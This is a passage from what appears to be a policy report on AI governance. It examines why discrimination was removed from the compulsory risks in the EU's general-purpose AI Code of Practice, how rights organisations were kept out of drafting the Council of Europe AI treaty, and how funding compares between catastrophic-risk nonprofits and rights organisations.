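The chairs were probably right that the Act requires some link to advanced capabilities, but wrong to conclude that they could make a whole class of risks optional. A company can't know whether its model's bias grows with its abilities until it tests for bias, and the third draft let companies skip that test.

A voluntary code can't narrow the Act's obligations. If discrimination is a systemic risk of a particular model, the provider must assess it regardless of the chairs' list. But the list matters a good deal in practice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance, and a company that has followed the Code will feel little pressure to do more.

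### The chairs' other reasons

The chairs also chose between risks for practical reasons. In the European Commission's second draft, they preferred risks that were recognised in major international frameworks, that model developers could assess, and that companies or researchers had already shown to be measurable.

Discrimination meets most of these criteria. International frameworks cover it, and researchers have measured it for years. CDT Europe cited studies of bias in hiring and medicine, and of bias related to dialect. Discrimination is harder for a developer to assess because the harm to job applicants, for example, depends on how recruiters use the model. But the harm from manipulation also depends on how people use a model, and manipulation stayed on the compulsory list.

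Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, suspected a more tactical reason. In its *EU AI Act* (2024), the company pointed out that several large developers had already published safety frameworks on much the same topics as the first draft's list. The drafters needed companies to agree to the Code, and companies would presumably agree more readily to work they were already doing. Hugging Face thought this sidelined smaller developers and outside groups. It also called loss of control "a speculative notion".

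Hugging Face had its own interest, since many of its users are small developers who would struggle to pay for such tests. Its explanation also concerns the first draft, in which discrimination was still one of the compulsory risks. It helps explain why catastrophic risks were included from the start, but not why discrimination was removed from the compulsory risks four months later.

According to CDT, the chairs' stated reason in the third draft for making risks to fundamental rights optional was that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. Most of the AI Act's duties on rights fall on companies that build a finished system, such as recruitment software, or on the organisations that use it.

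There is something to this. A recruiter can see which applicants the software rejects, and the company that trained the underlying model usually can't. But CDT found gaps in every law the chairs mentioned:

- **The AI Act's other chapters:** only public bodies and some private ones have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. A software maker must deal with the risks it can reduce through its own design, but it probably can't remove a bias in someone else's model.
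- **Data protection law:** regulators were still working out how it applies to AI models.
- **The Digital Services Act:** its duty to assess risks covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act:** it applies to companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.

The third draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but didn't require them to share that information with the companies building on the model. Leaving those companies to deal with discrimination would have been easier to defend if the chairs had given them the means to do so.

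The reason applies equally to risks that stayed compulsory. Hacking is a crime, and the AI Act itself bans some manipulative systems, but the chairs didn't leave hacking or manipulation to other laws.

### Who caused the demotion?

The best evidence against the companies is that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional risk in the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found the request in confidential lobby papers that the two companies had sent to EU governments. The chairs then made this change in the third draft.

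The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same template, but not that the chairs changed the text because of them. The companies had ways to press the point, since the chairs met representatives of the member states and held separate workshops with model providers. But no published record shows what anyone said about discrimination in those meetings.

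*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, later asked the chairs to make harmful manipulation optional too. It gave similar reasons: manipulation was "not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities", it depended on how people used a model, and another part of the AI Act already dealt with it. The chairs kept manipulation on the compulsory list, which suggests that an industry request backed by a legal argument was not enough to make a risk optional.

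The wording of the second draft may explain this. In it, the chairs described manipulation as a risk "specific to high-impact capabilities of models", but discrimination as arising from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Discrimination was the entry that least fitted the chairs' own legal test, and the one Google and Microsoft wanted to remove.

The drafters' safety background explains less than the crowding-out charge suggests. Bengio, Privitera and the others from catastrophic-risk work had put their names to two drafts that made assessing the risk of discrimination compulsory, and the group's membership didn't change before March. The pressure around them did change, after Donald Trump returned to office and his vice president attacked regulation in Paris. Virkkunen promised at about the same time that the Code would add no "extra burden", according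 to Corporate Europe Observatory.

Their background may have had a less direct effect. An equality lawyer in one of the safety groups could have rewritten the discrimination entry to meet the legal test, as the chairs had done for manipulation. Almost nobody responsible for the chapter had that training. This is speculation, but it fits the weak wording in December and how easily the entry was dropped in March.

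The AI Office probably also had a part in this. It gave the chairs legal advice and added a note to the European Commission's second draft saying that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they signed the Code. The office thought the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead. So officials were already treating the list as a question of legal interpretation before the chairs shortened it.

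The chairs most likely removed discrimination from the list because companies asked them to and a narrow reading of the law already gave them a reason to agree. Without the lobbying, they might well have kept it, since they had done so for two drafts despite its poor fit with that reading. They would also have had trouble justifying the change without the legal argument. There is no sign that a catastrophic-risk nonprofit asked for the removal, which did nothing to strengthen the rules on weapons or loss of control.

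### The final text

In July 2025 the chairs kept the four compulsory risks (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), which the final Code calls "specified systemic risks". They did not return discrimination to that list, but they restored a duty to consider it.

Under Measure 2.1 of the final text, a company must identify other systemic risks in three steps. It first lists risks that could come from its model and could be systemic, covering every type of harm in the AI Act's definition, including harm to fundamental rights. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, and finally decides which are systemic risks of its model.

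Appendix 1.1 gives examples of risks that companies "will draw upon" when they compile the list. These include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The chairs also expanded the possible sources of risk to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The second draft's list of dangerous capabilities had no similar entry. The addition makes it easier to argue that a risk to rights comes from what a model can do.

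The final text kept the narrow legal test, however. Appendix 1.2.1 still makes being "specific to high-impact capabilities" an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. A company must consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk, but it may exclude it if it concludes that the bias is unrelated to such capabilities.

The rules are also looser for a rights risk that passes the test. For the four specified risks, a company has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. This makes sense for discrimination, which doesn't divide neatly into levels of capability, but it also gives companies more room to set themselves an easy standard.

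### A model that gives biased hiring advice

Suppose a company sells an advanced model, and another firm builds it into software that recruiters across Europe use to rank job applicants. The model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names.

The second draft would have required the developer to assess this risk and to state in advance what level of it would be unacceptable. The risk is almost identical to the chairs' example of large-scale discrimination.

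Under the third draft, the developer could have stopped considering the bias after observing that older and weaker models show it too, since it would then not be specific to the model's advanced capabilities. The outside assessors wouldn't have had to raise it. The firm selling the recruitment software would have been left to find the bias, probably without knowing how the developer had looked for it. Many of the recruiters, as private employers, would have had no duty to assess the effect on applicants' rights.

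Under the final Code, the developer can't stop so early. When it draws up its list, it has to consider risks to non-discrimination and take account of past incidents and what it knows about similar models. Possible sources of risk include discriminatory bias and the number of businesses using the model. If the developer finds that the bias has grown with the model's abilities, or that recruiters hand over decisions because the model is capable, it has good grounds to treat the risk as systemic. It must then test the model, estimate the harm, and hold back or fix the model if the risk is unacceptable.

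The provider could also reach the opposite conclusion and say, as before, that weaker models are just as biased. But under the final text it must first consider the risk and analyse its nature and sources. As in the earlier drafts, it must also report its risk assessment to the AI Office, so an official can ask how it reached that conclusion. Unless somebody asks, the result for the applicants may be the same as under the third draft.

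### What companies' frameworks cover

Each signatory must also write a safety framework describing how it manages systemic risks in general. The frameworks that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others had published before the Code was final dealt with extreme risks, and the Code makes it easy to keep that focus. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, is written for a hypothetical developer "aiming to address potential catastrophic risks". METR chose that scope because catastrophic risks are its field, and no company has to copy it. A developer that did copy it would have a framework written largely in the Code's terms but would still have to do most of its work on discrimination.

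A company may have considered discrimination even if its framework doesn't mention it, because companies identify risks separately for each model. The model reports, which go to the AI Office, are better evidence. The office can also influence those reports, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the office and the scientific panel when they list possible risks. If either body told signatories that advanced models were producing biased hiring decisions on a large scale, a developer would find it hard to leave discrimination out.

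## Were rights organisations also shut out where catastrophic-risk nonprofits had little presence?

At the summits and in the drafting of the EU Code, rights organisations lost influence while people worried about catastrophe were present, which makes it hard to separate those people's influence from that of governments and companies. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is a useful comparison because catastrophic-risk nonprofits took very little part in it. Although the treaty is about human rights, the states negotiating it still excluded rights organisations from the meetings where they drafted it.

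### From an open committee to a closed group

The Council of Europe prepared the treaty in two stages. From 2019 to 2021 an ad hoc committee, CAHAI, studied whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of CAIDP recalled in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that civil society observers attended all of CAHAI's meetings for two years and contributed suggestions. They didn't get everything they wanted, but the result was fairly close to their position. CAHAI recommended a treaty that applied to both public bodies and companies and provided for human oversight of AI systems, as De Capitani notes in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*.

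The Committee on AI took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. At its second meeting, in September, it discussed a first text, the "zero draft", and set up a drafting group limited to potential parties to the treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session, some delegations, which the report doesn't name, had asked for a smaller group and wanted to publish a description of the draft only after agreeing on its main elements.

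Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) says that the United States requested and obtained closed drafting meetings. It did so to keep countries' positions from becoming public, according to an earlier Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the committee never formally took the decision to close the meetings in September, and that the secretariat wrote it into the minutes under American pressure. The Council of Europe's list of decisions from that meeting does record it. Either way, the committee reconsidered the question in January 2023 and kept the drafting meetings closed.

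### What the observers asked for and what the chair offered

Before the January meeting, six observers wrote to the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to join the drafting group or, failing that, to sit in and listen. They were AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, Homo Digitalis, Fair Trials, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Conference of INGOs, which represents international nonprofits at the Council of Europe. Four member states supported letting outsiders observe more closely, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) for January, but the committee refused both requests.

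Schneider gave several reasons. The committee had already made its decision. The Council of Europe involves outsiders in its treaty work but had never opened every step to them. CAHAI had already consulted them widely, and its findings had gone into the draft. Schneider also promised a plenary before and after each drafting session. Observers could propose wording at the plenary before the session, receive the revised text with an explanation within a few days after it, and comment again up to and during the next plenary.

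On paper this was a decent offer, and much better than what guests at Bletchley had. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* records that the committee also published drafts in February, July and December 2023. Observers could see what had changed, but they didn't hear which state had wanted the change or what it would have accepted instead. Campaigners trying to persuade a government need to know this. Negotiators have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a delegate may want to suggest a compromise that ministers at home would disown. The committee could have addressed this concern by binding observers to confidentiality, but the minutes don't record anyone proposing it.

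De Capitani, a trustee of CAIDP's European arm, also doubted that the procedure would work at the last meeting, in March 2024. That meeting was due to start with drafting and finish with a plenary, so observers would have less than 24 hours to read the revised treaty.

The CAIDP paper objected that the Council of Europe was following the wrong precedent. States had negotiated its 2001 Cybercrime Convention largely as police cooperation, whereas civil society had taken part when they updated its privacy convention. The paper also argued that governments sent officials from economic ministries instead of human-rights experts because the EU wanted the treaty to match its AI Act. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2022) for the September meeting only partly supports this. Austria and Ireland sent officials from economic ministries, but Germany, Denmark and Estonia sent people from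 their justice ministries.

The 46 members share the blame with the United States, which was an observer state without a vote. They could have turned its request down, but they seem to have agreed because they wanted an American signature on the treaty. The closed group kept out companies as well as rights organisations. In July 2023 the civil society observers complained that it also excluded the Council of Europe's own participating bodies, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023).

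### How far catastrophic-risk nonprofits took part

The Future Society was an observer at CAHAI in 2020 and 2021, and the new committee's terms of reference let it keep that status. No catastrophic-risk nonprofit, including The Future Society, appears among the participants in September 2022, when the committee created the drafting group. In January 2024, at the second-to-last negotiating session, the Council of Europe listed The Future Society with no representative and did not list the Future of Life Institute. Pour Demain sent its founder. About a dozen rights-focused organisations attended, and CAIDP alone had six people there.

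The catastrophic-risk nonprofits could probably have attended if they had applied. Six organisations applied for observer status at the September and January meetings, including Fair Trials, 5Rights Foundation and the European consumer organisation BEUC, and the committee admitted all six. The catastrophic-risk nonprofits may have thought that a human-rights treaty would do little about the dangers they worked on, or they may have lacked the staff to attend.

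Attendance lists don't show every kind of influence. The Future Society may have contributed to CAHAI's early documents, and a nonprofit could have lobbied a ministry without going to Strasbourg. But nothing in the minutes or press reports suggests that a catastrophic-risk nonprofit wanted the drafting closed. Pour Demain, the only one that took a visible part, signed the July 2023 protest alongside Access Now and AlgorithmWatch (Müller, *Battle in Strasbourg*).

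### Companies

The July 2023 statement asked for a binding treaty with a broad definition of AI, public assessments of AI's effects on human rights, criteria for banning unacceptable systems, and effective redress and oversight. By March 2024, when the text was nearly final, the campaign had narrowed to two demands. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024) asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. According to CAIDP, more than 90 other organisations and prominent academics supported the campaign.

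The argument over whether the treaty should cover companies had begun at the September 2022 meeting, where some delegations wanted it to deal mainly with public authorities, and it became the main dispute of the negotiations. According to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, the United States led the opposition to covering companies, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) adds Israel to the group and says these states threatened not to sign. The EU wanted companies included.

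American industry wanted companies left out of the treaty. During the January 2024 session, a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken recommended strongly against "binding standards for private industry" and warned against ceding authority to "an unelected European body". The letter is on the website of SIIA, a software trade association, as *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024). Euractiv had reported the American position the previous June, so the letter can't explain it, though earlier lobbying might. Meta had sent five people to the September 2022 plenary, more than AlgorithmWatch, but Meta, Google and Microsoft sent nobody to the January 2024 session, perhaps because they trusted governments to argue for them.

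The states settled on a compromise. Under Article 3, a state that joins must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's main duties to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures".

The first declarations show how much choice the treaty leaves its parties over how to cover private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the treaty's duties to private companies. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without saying what they are. The EU will apply the duties through its AI Act, which it had already passed, so the treaty probably gives a software company in Berlin few new obligations.

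Reporters Without Borders objected that the treaty lets states leave companies to regulate themselves, according to Digital Watch's *RSF urges countries adopting CoE’s AI Framework to avoid self-regulation*. This slightly overstates the problem, because states must still address the risks somehow, but a government could try to defend voluntary pledges as appropriate measures. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly also noticed the unequal treatment and urged states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratify it.

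### National security

Rights organisations did worse on national security. States don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human-rights law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all.

The demand on defence had little chance from the start, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes defence from its work, and the zero draft already left military matters out for that reason. On national security, the campaigners had no strong ally in the negotiations. The European Commission wanted the treaty to fit the AI Act, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the early 2024 draft's exemptions, which were much broader than the AI Act's own, to that effort.

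Other provisions shrank too. The zero draft named practices that states might prohibit, such as some kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition. The final treaty only requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on particular uses. In January 2023 the committee decided to put the detailed method for assessing AI's effects on rights in a separate document that isn't legally binding.

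Seats in the drafting group might not have changed much of this. The EU had a seat and far more bargaining power than any nonprofit, and it still had to compromise on companies. Silent observers would mainly have gained information, which they could have taken to parliaments and newspapers while the text could still be changed. Such information can matter. For example, members of the US House of Representatives cited Euractiv's report on the exclusion of nonprofits in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, that urged the American delegation to support provisions against algorithmic discrimination.

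### A treaty not yet in force

All five states that had resisted covering companies have signed the treaty, but it was not in force in late October 2026 because only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so at least four more parties have to ratify, including three that are. Those three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries.

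For now, the treaty does not bind any company. The EU's voluntary Code, backed by a law already in force, has more practical effect on the firms that build advanced models.

### How much the comparison can prove

In Strasbourg, states kept rights organisations out of the drafting at the request of a government that wanted privacy for its negotiators. No catastrophic-risk nonprofit was at the meeting where they did this. So when rights organisations are absent, catastrophic-risk nonprofits haven't necessarily taken their places. India's exclusion of civil society from the leaders' day in New Delhi suggests the same.

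But this doesn't clear the nonprofits of the charge elsewhere. A government can shut campaigners out of one process for its own reasons and still listen too much to one group of them in another. The treaty doesn't show who persuaded the British government to focus Bletchley on catastrophe, or why the AI Office chose so few people with a rights background for the Code's safety chapter.

Government delegates write treaties and usually keep close control of a binding text, but the AI Office handed the Code to thirteen outside experts, whose backgrounds could affect the wording much more directly. The drafting group in Strasbourg excluded both companies and nonprofits, whereas in Brussels companies had workshops that neither rights organisations nor catastrophic-risk nonprofits had.

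The committee closed its drafting group two months before the release of ChatGPT and eight months before the statement on extinction, when few governments were paying attention to catastrophic-risk nonprofits. Their absence in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of what they might have done with the access they had a year later. They could still have joined in 2023, but Pour Demain was the only one at the January 2024 session.

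The British government had defended the Bletchley agenda by saying that other bodies, including the Council of Europe, could better deal with harms such as discrimination. A few months later, it was among the states trying to exempt companies from the Council of Europe's treaty. Rights organisations therefore had reason to distrust an arrangement that addressed catastrophic risk at a summit with the heads of AI companies and left their own concerns to the Council of Europe. The catastrophic-risk nonprofits had welcomed the summit's focus, but it was Britain that argued for weaker rules in the treaty negotiations.

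Better framing could not have solved the problem either. Human rights were in the treaty's title and the committee's mandate from the beginning, so rights organisations didn't have to compete with bioweapons or loss of control for a place on the agenda, but they still failed to get equal rules for companies.

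## How much money does each camp have, and does it buy influence?

Donors give far more to work on catastrophic risks from AI than to rights organisations' work on AI, and the gap has grown quickly since 2024. Most of the catastrophic-risk money pays for technical research, which doesn't get anyone into drafting meetings. The two camps' spending on policy work in Brussels is much closer to equal, and technology companies outspend both many times over.

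### Grants for work on catastrophic risk

AlgorithmWatch's figure of $336 million is a total over several years. Loi and colleagues took it from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, which gives it as Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety since 2017. Spending in 2023 was about $46 million. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give nearly the same total, $330 million, for the period up to 2023, so the figure was already old when AlgorithmWatch used it in September 2025. The LessWrong post also leaves out work on fairness, privacy and jobs, so it doesn't show how much rights organisations received.

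Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends much more. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The funder expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than AlgorithmWatch's figure for the whole period since 2017.

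Other donors are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026. Its estimates for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, rise from $30 million to $100 million, and those for the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 total roughly $1.8 billion, but many are guesses from public information, and some grants are counted twice because one funder gives to another. About a seventh of that total is from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so that money depends on how well the company does.

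Very little of this money is spent on competing directly for places in a drafting process. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, also for technical work. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a separate total for policy in that update. But its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for projects that included policy, law and international coordination. Ten grants at the top of that range would cost $20 million a year, which is about 2% of what the funder expects to commit in 2026 but would be a very large sum for a rights organisation.

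General-support grants are also hard to classify as research or advocacy, because the recipient can spend them as it likes. Open Philanthropy's total includes $4 million of general support that it gave the Center for AI Safety in April 2023, a month before the center published its statement on extinction. The grant funded the organisation that wrote the statement, but it may have had nothing to do with the statement itself.

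### Grants for rights work

Europe's main pooled fund for rights-minded work on AI, the European AI & Society Fund, is far smaller. In January 2026 its *About Us* page put its total funding since 2020 at over €14.5 million, for 70 organisations and 14 individual fellows in 26 countries. By September the fund put the total lower, at €13.6 million, for organisations in 27 countries. A running total can't normally fall, so the fund must have changed what it counts, most likely by leaving out the fellows. On either figure, it has given out a little over €2 million a year. That should rise, because the fund says in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that it raised €10 million in 18 months.

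Comparing this fund with Coefficient Giving exaggerates the gap, since one is a European pool and the other a global funder. American foundations have pledged much more. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, the White House announced that ten philanthropies, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations, would put more than $200 million into AI in the public interest. In October 2025 Humanity AI, a coalition led by MacArthur and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years. Both pledges cover much more than advocacy, including education and work. They also share several donors, so adding them could count some money twice. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, which is still about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026.

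Rights organisations also have trouble planning ahead. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), many grantees said they would have to cut back or stop their AI work without another grant, and some could offer staff only short contracts. The grantees relied heavily on a few foundations, including Open Society and Luminate. Two years later, advocates quoted in Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of Trump* said funders were moving towards short-term geopolitical concerns and away from social justice.

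### Spending on policy work in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute is the richest campaigning organisation in either camp. Its spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 (ProPublica, *Future Of Life Institute*) to $46.2 million in 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Finances*). It gave more than half of the 2025 money to other organisations, but the $5.8 million it spent on media and outreach was still about double EDRi's entire budget.

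The Future of Life Institute spends a small part of its money on lobbying the EU. It spent €446,619 in 2024, including salaries and a consultancy, according to its entry in the EU lobby register, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the network's advocacy spending at €670,410, though this also covers subjects such as data protection and police surveillance. The latest figure for EDRi's lobbying staff in LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* dates from 2020. The Future Society had a total budget of just under €2 million in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024).

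Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the amounts that technology companies and their associations declared in the same register. The total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* also gives the number of lobbyists.

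| Organisation | Total spending or budget | Declared policy spending | Full-time-equivalent lobbyists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2m (2025) | €0.45m, EU only (2024) | 3.25 (2024) | Future of Life Institute; Longterm Wiki |
| The Future Society | €1.99m (2023) | Not declared | 2 (2023) | LobbyFacts |
| EDRi | €2.39m (2025) | €0.67m, all subjects (2025) | 5.5 (2020) | EDRi; LobbyFacts |
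| Technology industry | Not comparable | €151m, all digital subjects (2025) | 890 (2025) | Agence Europe; Digital Watch |

Meta alone spends more than €10 million a year on EU lobbying, over twenty times as much as the Future of Life Institute. The tech industry's lobbying budget covers every digital law, but it lobbied most on AI in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

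Organisations fill in these registers themselves, and the entries can be odd. In Germany's register, the Future of Life Institute declared no money or staff time for lobbying in 2025 but named three people who lobby for it (Lobbyregister, *Future of Life Institute*, 2026). LobbyFacts warns that EDRi may have overstated its 2020 figures. The table shows that the two camps operate on a similar scale in Brussels, but it is not reliable enough to rank them.

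### How money could turn into a place

The simplest way to turn money into influence is to pay someone to follow the text. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people to keep up with the EU Code. The Future Society's two full-time-equivalent staff could concentrate on advanced AI, while EDRi's 19 full-time staff had to cover many more laws. The Future Society listed the Code among its targets, and between October 2023 and June 2024 it had five meetings about the AI Act with members of commissioners' private offices.

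A modest grant can also pay for policy staff at a rights organisation. The European Disability Forum says it relied on digital-rights groups for guidance until money from the European AI & Society Fund paid for a full-time AI policy officer.

Money can also increase the number of organisations making the same case. The Future of Life Institute gave The Future Society €365,000 in 2023, about 18% of its budget. An official who hears from both may think that two independent organisations have reached the same view, which may be true. EDRi also passed over €200,000 to its members and partners in 2025, but they are openly part of one network.

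In 2023, the European AI & Society Fund feared that publicity around the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI training would lead policymakers to take the institute's position for "the 'civil society view'" and overlook groups that work on rights. The fund also described the institute as largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation. Musk provided early money, but the institute says its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values Buterin's 2021 gift at $665.8 million.

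Paying for a field of experts before governments need one is the slowest way to buy influence, and probably the most important. Campos, who runs SaferAI, and Schiff describe how Open Philanthropy's grants supported students, fellowships, conferences and new organisations for years before ChatGPT. When ministers wanted advice on advanced AI in 2023, the people supported by these grants had publications and test results to offer. At least three of the six catastrophic-risk nonprofits on the Bletchley list had received money from Open Philanthropy or from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances. A fourth, the Future of Life Institute, has Tallinn on its board and has taken donations from him.

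This doesn't show that the British government invited these organisations because of their donors. An organisation that is good at testing models may attract both grants and invitations. But some of the invited organisations would hardly have existed in 2023 without the grants.

### The funded advisers in Washington

The most direct charge is that a donor paid for people inside government. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico published the article on 13 October 2023, less than three weeks before Bletchley. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. An extract in The Living Library lists current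 and former fellows at the Department of Defense, the State Department and two congressional committees important for AI rules.

Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from rules on present harms. Fortune (2023) said Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is probably too strong, since the funder publishes a database of its grants, but someone lobbying a senator's office might not have known who paid the adviser.

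Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, told Politico that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon had become independent of Open Philanthropy but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from that funder.

Later reporting has added some evidence of influence, mostly through think tanks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. Matheny had also sat on Horizon's advisory board. Think tank heads like to take credit for policy, so his claim may be exaggerated, but it is more specific evidence than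 a list of job placements.

Founders Pledge, which recommends the programme to donors, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. The programme is evidently good at supplying staff, but this doesn't show what they advised, and nobody appears to have traced a fellow's advice into a summit declaration, the EU Code or the Council of Europe's treaty.

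### Technology money in rights organisations

Digital-rights groups face a similar accusation. In *Tech money in civil society*, Goldenfein and Mann (2022) traced payments from large technology companies to such groups and found long-term financial relationships. They suggest that this money encourages ideas such as individual control over data, which they think obscure the conflict between platforms and users. They concede that they can't directly show a link between the payments and the groups' positions.

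Some of the money came from lawsuit settlements. When a company settles a privacy case with millions of users, a court may approve giving part of the money to nonprofits instead of sending each user a few cents. Goldenfein and Mann list such payments to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), among others. According to Fortune's *Google and Facebook's new tactic in the tech wars* (2012), CDT received $340,000 in voluntary donations from Google in 2010 and $500,000 from a Google settlement the next year.

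CDT's later conduct is a fair test of whether such money buys influence. In 2025 it attacked the third draft of the EU Code for making the assessment of discrimination optional, a change Google had asked for. But donations from 2010 are old evidence, and CDT might have been gentler on a subject closer to Google's business.

EDRi received about €417,000 from companies in 2025, or 17% of its income. Vodafone Germany gave €250,000, Mozilla €109,000 and the search company DuckDuckGo €43,000. EDRi says in *Funding* that a single corporate donation may not exceed 7.5% of the previous year's income. Vodafone's contribution would be within that limit only if EDRi's 2024 income exceeded €3.3 million, or if the money came as several donations. Mozilla and DuckDuckGo compete with Google, so they have a commercial reason to support a group that wants stricter rules for it.

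Few of the smaller European groups seem to take corporate donations. Only one grantee in the European AI & Society Fund's 2023 survey reported any, though the survey was voluntary. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute depends on one donor, which provided 99% of its income in 2025, according to an auditor's note in its *Financial Statements*. The donor was almost certainly the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation that gave it $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. The foundation probably holds what remains of Vitalik Buterin's gift, but Buterin doesn't control how the institute uses it. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that in March 2026 he distanced himself from the institute's turn to political advocacy and said he had expected it to cash out at most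 $25 million of the gift, which raised about $500 million.

### Does the money explain the places?

The largest sums came too late to explain most of the disputed decisions. Coefficient Giving's billion-dollar year is 2026, after the Bletchley and Paris summits and the drafting of the Code. A fair test of whether money bought influence has to use the budgets of 2023 and 2024, when catastrophic-risk work was well funded but had far less money than in 2026.

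More money often did not bring more access. The Future of Life Institute had Buterin's 2021 gift and could easily have sent someone to Strasbourg for the treaty negotiations, but it took no visible part. Funding for AI safety was rising when the French hosts dropped most of the subject from the Paris summit. In Brussels, the institute spent money on the Code but got neither a chair's position nor the access that companies had. In its 2025 entry on the Code in Germany's lobby register, the institute said it wanted compulsory testing by qualified, independent third parties, which would not have taken anything away from rights organisations.

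Rights organisations have also won changes without much money. EDRi, a network with a budget of about €2.4 million, says the Commission adopted its recommendations "to a large extent" in the 2025 guidelines on AI practices banned by the AI Act. This is EDRi's own assessment, but the Commission evidently listened to EDRi on a subject the network knew well.

The companies best fit the theory that money buys influence, since they had the largest budgets and the closest access to the Code's chairs. But they would probably have had much of that access anyway, because officials needed them to sign the Code.

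Donors' money probably did influence the choice of experts. The AI Office wanted people who understood how to test advanced models, and catastrophic-risk funders had spent years helping to train such people. Rights funders had paid for lawyers, investigators and campaigners, who were well prepared to criticise the Code's treatment of discrimination but less likely to be chosen to write a chapter on model testing.

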